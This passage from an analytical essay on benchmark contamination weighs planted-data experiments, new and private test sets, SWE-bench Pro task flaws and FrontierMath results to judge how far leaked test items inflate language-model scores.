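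The gain was just as large on the half of the mysteries that the model had not trained on. If it had memorized particular stories, it should have done better on the half it had trained on. It probably learned from Claude's solutions how to approach this kind of mystery, which is closer to training on the test task than to memorization. Solutions from a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, produced smaller gains, which fits this explanation. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned on the texts in the corpus most similar to MuSR, and accuracy barely changed. But those texts were not murder mysteries, so newly written mysteries with Claude's solutions would have been a better control.

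The results on MBPP were different. Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the practiced half and by only 2.4 on the other half, as one would expect from memorization. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 points on the practiced half and 7.2 on the other. They also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate Python benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have become better at writing Python.

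The researchers then tried to imitate a realistic amount of contamination. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test problem. They mixed duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate and trained a second copy of the model on clean data only. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated Olmo 3 led the clean one by 16.9 points on mysteries whose duplicates it had seen and by 11.4 points on the rest. The contaminated versions of two Qwen models from Alibaba led their clean versions by 13 to 15 points on the first group and 10 to 11 points on the second.

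The contaminated Olmo 3 model's lead over the clean one on unseen mysteries is weaker evidence than it looks. There was no lead after five passes, and more than half of the final lead comes from the clean model's accuracy falling from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

The amount of planted data also seems unrealistically high. The same search found no duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data or in the sample of its pretraining data. People often reinvent short programming exercises like MBPP's, but they are unlikely to reinvent a long story that a program generated from a logic tree. Because the rate applies to each of 125 mysteries, duplicates made up 5% of all the training examples. The same share of Olmo 3's main fine-tuning set, which has 2 million examples, would be 100,000 duplicates.

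Even for MBPP the rate seems high. If it held for each of the 257 test problems, up to a tenth of all training examples would duplicate one of them. The 11.4 points are better understood as the effect of training heavily on one benchmark's puzzles than as an estimate of what accidental contamination adds.

### Tasks whose answers cannot be derived

Singh designed tasks that a better method could not help solve. Each task shows a database or Python problem, a key, and four values that might complete the program. A private registry links the key to the correct value. A model that has not seen the registry can only guess, and will be right 25% of the time.

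Singh split the tasks in half and trained two adapters (small sets of extra parameters added to an existing model), each on the registry entries for one half. Every task therefore has a score from an adapter that saw its answer and one from an adapter that did not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the type of task and on whether the underlying model was Mistral 7B or the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Rewording the tasks left gains of 3.2 to 10.3 points, and renaming the data fields left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points.

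The key stayed the same in every version, so a model could still use it to recall the answer. Recall evidently doesn't depend on the exact wording, but the models had no method to learn here. Singh's settings also partly determined the size of the gains. Each adapter saw every relevant entry 64 times, but Singh ran the adapters at well under full strength.

### Why some gains survive rewording

Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording eliminated the gain from planted test data, while Singh found that most of the gain remained. In the MuSR experiments, the gain extended even to mysteries the model had not seen in any form. The experiments differ in several respects, so these results don't contradict each other.

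One difference between the experiments is model size. The MATH models had at most 344 million parameters and could do almost no competition mathematics, so they had little ability to build on. Olmo 3 had 7 billion parameters and could already solve two thirds of the MuSR mysteries, where guessing would solve half. The training stage also differs. The MATH problems were mixed into pretraining on general web text, whereas the MuSR duplicates and registry entries came in fine-tuning, when a model is learning how to respond to a particular kind of request.

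The content of the planted data may matter most. The MATH models were trained on verbatim copies of the benchmark's solutions, while Olmo 3 was trained on step-by-step reasoning written by a much stronger model. Exact duplicates of MuSR mysteries improved results on the other mysteries as much as semantic duplicates did, so verbatim repetition does not in itself prevent a model from learning a method. It may prevent this when the solution is a few lines of code, as in MBPP.

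Nobody has yet varied size, stage and material one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes. Pretraining alone probably doesn't rule out carry-over. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which further pretraining on translated benchmarks raised scores on the English originals.

### Equal fine-tuning as a correction

Instead of trying to remove exposure, an evaluator can give every model the same practice before the test. This is how Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K. They described accuracy A with the equation

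A = α·max(0, log C − k) + θN + r,

where C is pretraining compute, k is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, r is the accuracy from guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The number θ is then the newer models' lead at equal compute (7 points on MMLU, 19 on GSM8K).

The fine-tuning used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models caught up because they gained a lot from this training, while newer models had already been trained on the tasks and gained little. The correction also moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking. It reduced the apparent improvement since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of compute to about a sixth of its original size.

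To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned copies of only the older models on the task data. The copies gained a lead over the originals much like that of the newer models. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the originals and the copies on the same data, the lead disappeared, as it should if the correction works.

The disappearance of the lead after fine-tuning does not by itself rule out leaked test items, because fine-tuning can also make a model forget. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's training problems made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions. The question format provides better evidence. Whether the newer models led on ARC and HellaSwag had already depended on it, and their lead on MMLU vanished when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities of the written-out answers instead of asking for a letter.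 A model that had memorized the answers should have had an advantage in both formats, so they attribute the lead mainly to practice with lettered questions.

Equal fine-tuning requires suitable practice data, enough computation to train every model, and access to the models' parameters or a fine-tuning service. The access requirement makes it hard to apply to many commercial models. The 56 models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't cover the gains of 2026.

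### From planted doses to frontier models

In these experiments, planting test data raised scores by anywhere from zero to more than 90 points (for the most contaminated MATH models). The gain depended on the benchmark, the model, the number of copies planted and the amount of training that followed. Outsiders usually don't know how many copies of a test were in a frontier model's training data, or when in training they appeared. The largest model that any of these researchers pretrained from scratch had 1.6 billion parameters.

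Extrapolating from small models is risky because model size and the amount of training text have opposite effects. Larger models gained more from a leak when trained on the same amount of text. Four copies of the leaked test data added 5 points for a 124-million-parameter model and 20 for one with 1.6 billion. The gain shrank when a model of the same size was trained on more text. Bordt and colleagues saw no clear trend when both grew together, so it is uncertain whether a leak would help frontier models more or less than small ones.

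The gain in points also depends on a model's starting accuracy. The 1.6-billion-parameter model in the table failed 48% of the withheld questions. Four copies cut that failure rate by about a third, which added 15.6 points. For a model that fails only 10% of a benchmark, the same proportional cut would add 3.2 points, even if the entire test set had leaked.

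## Scores on new, hidden and rewritten tests

Planted-data experiments measure the exposure effect in models whose training the researchers control. For a finished commercial model, researchers can instead write a second test of the same kind and difficulty, with problems the model cannot have seen. If part of the old score came from leaked items, the model should do worse on the new test.

In the formula S = t + c·m·(1 − t), the score on the new test estimates t, and the gap between the old and new scores estimates the inflation, c·m·(1 − t), without researchers needing to know c or m separately. Harder problems on the new test also widen the gap, so the accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the two tests match in difficulty. Imperfect matching matters less for measuring gains from one model to another. If the new test is 5 points harder for both models, both scores fall by 5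 points and the gain stays the same.

A new test removes only the benefit of having seen particular problems. A model trained on thousands of similar problems will do well on both the old test and the new one, so training on the test task leaves no gap between the two scores.

### GSM1k

The best-known comparison of this kind is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), though the models in it are long out of date. It used GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned to imitate GSM8K.

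People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new one with the same number. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. After a further audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained. The researchers dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

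They then used human annotators to check whether the two tests matched. Annotators asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k was if anything slightly easier.

The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points. An earlier version of the paper gave 13, a figure that *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* repeats. Scores for Microsoft's Phi models and for Mistral's models dropped at almost every size and release. Scores for the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all, and some Claude models did better on the new problems. Even the models whose scores dropped could do much of the arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k.

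Leaked test items explain only part of these drops. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training corpus, yet their scores barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

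The leading models' results don't prove that their training data was clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. More likely, the model could solve the problems whether or not it had seen them. Contamination therefore probably raised weaker models' GSM8K scores more, making the best models' lead look smaller than it was.

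### Fresh tests

A fresh test consists of problems written or published after the developer collected the model's training data. That data cannot include these problems, though it may include older ones with the same content.

OpenAI made such a comparison in 2026 for the skill of turning a known software vulnerability into a working attack. ExploitBench measures this with older vulnerabilities. Because models might have read about these in training, OpenAI also built a set of 20 serious vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives these scores:

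| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 21.5 points |
| June–August 2026 set | 5.5% | 39.0% | 33.5 points |

Astra scored 61 points lower on the recent vulnerabilities, but this is poor evidence of a leak. OpenAI did not match the two sets for difficulty, and the required attack may be impossible on some of the recent vulnerabilities.

The gain from one model to the next is more informative. Astra's lead on ExploitBench grew on the recent vulnerabilities, when it should have disappeared if it came only from having more of the old ones in its training data. A limit of 300 turns lowered Sol's score on the new set, but Astra would still lead by 27.5 points if Sol had scored the 11.5% it reached when it hit such limits less often. However, twenty vulnerabilities is a small sample, and the 100% ceiling may have hidden part of Astra's lead on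 the old set.

Mathematicians run a test that uses new research problems in each round. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten problems and had 30 experts grade the solutions. ProofCouncil, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and OpenAI's model on its own solved seven. Both results were two higher than in the previous round, although the two sets may not have been equally hard.

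Kimi K3, the model behind the one open-weight entry, solved none. The reviewers judged it weaker overall than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. On general benchmarks, however, open-weight models had been only about four months behind. Greater exposure to public benchmarks could explain the difference, but so could a particular weakness in research mathematics.

New tests don't stay unseen, because the next generation of models can train on them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* adds that constantly replacing the problems takes a lot of work and makes progress harder to track, since each generation is tested on different problems.

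A model with web access can also find an answer during the test, even if its training corpus was clean. A milder version of this happened on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. Epoch AI allows web searches on this benchmark, and a human mathematician would welcome such a paper too, but the model's success is weaker evidence that it could have done the skipped work. Cutting off internet access prevents such finds, but it also means testing models without a tool they normally have.

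### Privately held tests

A private test can stay useful longer because its owner never publishes the problems. But Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that to test a commercial model, the evaluator has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer may store it and later train on it. Zhang and colleagues took this risk with GSM1k, but they held back a few finished problems from the test in case the others leaked.

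Outsiders also have to trust the owner, who may have ties to a developer. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had access to all the problems and to the solutions for all but a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about it.

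Secrecy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing what the test measures, how it is scored and the evidence that it works, much as the College Board does for the SAT.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied too few private benchmarks to show that secrecy is useless. They found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated and reported no meaningful difference between public and private ones, but only four of the 60 were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, because there would be a 7% chance of that happening if private benchmarks saturated at the same rate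 as the whole sample.

Saturation is also different from contamination. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the highest level observed and too close together to tell the models apart. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its estimated random error, without asking why the scores are close. A secret test will saturate if several models learn to do the task, which they note can be a sign of real mastery, while a leaked test may remain unsaturated if only some models memorize it. Their result is therefore not evidence that private tests fail to prevent leaks.

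### Rewritten tests

Rewriting an old test takes less work than writing a new one. An evaluator can reword each problem, or turn it into a template and fill in new names and numbers for every run. A model cannot then succeed by reciting a solution word for word.

But a score that holds up after rewording may still depend on exposure. In the planted-data experiments, rewording eliminated the benefit in one case and left most of it in another. Zhang and colleagues also point out that templates cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, since the versions of each template differ only slightly in their numbers. A model that has learned the method for one version can solve the others.

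As with the reworded MMLU questions, a drop in accuracy may mean only that the new version is harder or less clear. If an evaluator adds last month's price to a word problem about buying apples, to see if the model ignores it, some readers would reasonably assume that the number matters. A fair comparison needs people to solve both versions, as Zhang and colleagues' annotators did with GSM8K and GSM1k.

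### Gains on SWE-bench Pro

If contamination explained most measured gains, scores should rise little on benchmarks with little leakage. SWE-bench Pro, another software engineering test, is a partial check. OpenAI found rarer and milder leaks in it than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Yet the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

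Exposure alone could produce this rise only if c·m were about 0.74. For instance, the newer model would need to have seen 86% of the tasks, and exposure would have to turn 86% of its failures on them into successes. That is hard to reconcile with rare and mild leaks. However, OpenAI published the leak check in February 2026, and it may not cover the models with the highest scores.

In the same article, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. A review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and a review by software engineers found 249. As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests reject correct solutions. Others check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

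Broken tasks cannot account for the whole gain. If the engineers' count is right, the least favorable case for the newer model is that it passed all 249 broken tasks and the older one passed none. Even then, the newer model would have passed 70% of the 482 sound tasks, compared with 35% for the older one.

Memorization may explain some of the passes on broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, which is more than the share that are sound, so it must have passed some broken ones. Part of this excess can come from tasks whose tests check too little, which make up 4% to 9% of the benchmark. A further 4 to 5 points must come from tasks whose flaws should usually make a correct solution fail. The model may have remembered what those tests required, but it may also have guessed, or the flaws may be less serious than the reviewers thought.

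### FrontierMath Tier 4

The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, models had solved every problem at least once and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems is an obvious reason to suspect its models' scores. It has 28 of the 48 private problems originally in Tier 4, with solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should do worse on the withheld problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 55% of the withheld problems and only 25% of those OpenAI had. On the easier Tiers 1–3, however,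 it solved 42% of the withheld problems and 52% of the rest. Neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant.

The published scores suggest that Astra benefited little, if at all, from access. After the June 2026 revision, Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of them. The revision removed seven problems, so at least 13 of the 20 withheld ones should remain, and Astra missed at most one of those. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8%, or 36 of 41, although Anthropic had no access to the private problems.

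The revision itself probably contributed to the rise from 5%, because a faulty answer key marks correct answers wrong, but the contribution must have been small. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems, including two public ones. Even if the original grading had marked every answer to those 19 wrong, a score of 5% on all 50 would have meant only about 8% on the other 31.

These results rule out direct access to the solutions as the main cause of the gain. Developers could still have trained heavily on similar problems, or stored the withheld questions during earlier tests and worked out the answers.

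### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot memorize an answer that nobody knows. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), others later translated the 18-page proof into 1.2 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

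In October 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and that another 27% settle special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of them. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. The full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems the model tried.

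The models must therefore be able to do mathematics beyond recalling published solutions, though they may still rely heavily on what they have read. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a range from reproducing a forgotten solution to combining known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians often do. It cites the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that it is often unclear where on this range an AI solution belongs.

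Such discoveries don't validate any particular benchmark score. A model that can prove new theorems may also have memorized a tenth of the questions in GPQA, which would still inflate its score there. Success in mathematics is only weak evidence of ability in other subjects. Companies also choose which discoveries to announce, and often don't disclose the number of failed attempts, the cost or the amount of human help. OpenAI did disclose roughly how many problems it tried in October, but Leech and colleagues note that it published the prompts for only ten of the results.

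Adamczewski and Bloom built the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark to measure this ability under controlled conditions. It consists of 68 Erdős problems, all unsolved as of August 2026, which Bloom chose for their importance and difficulty. Each model gets one attempt per problem, a budget of $300 and an offline collection of papers, and must write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

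Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems doesn't show that its 97.6% on Tier 4 was inflated, since the Erdős problems are much harder and writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When Epoch AI allowed more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 problems.

Solutions to these problems will eventually appear in training data. Epoch AI can correct for this by excluding problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.
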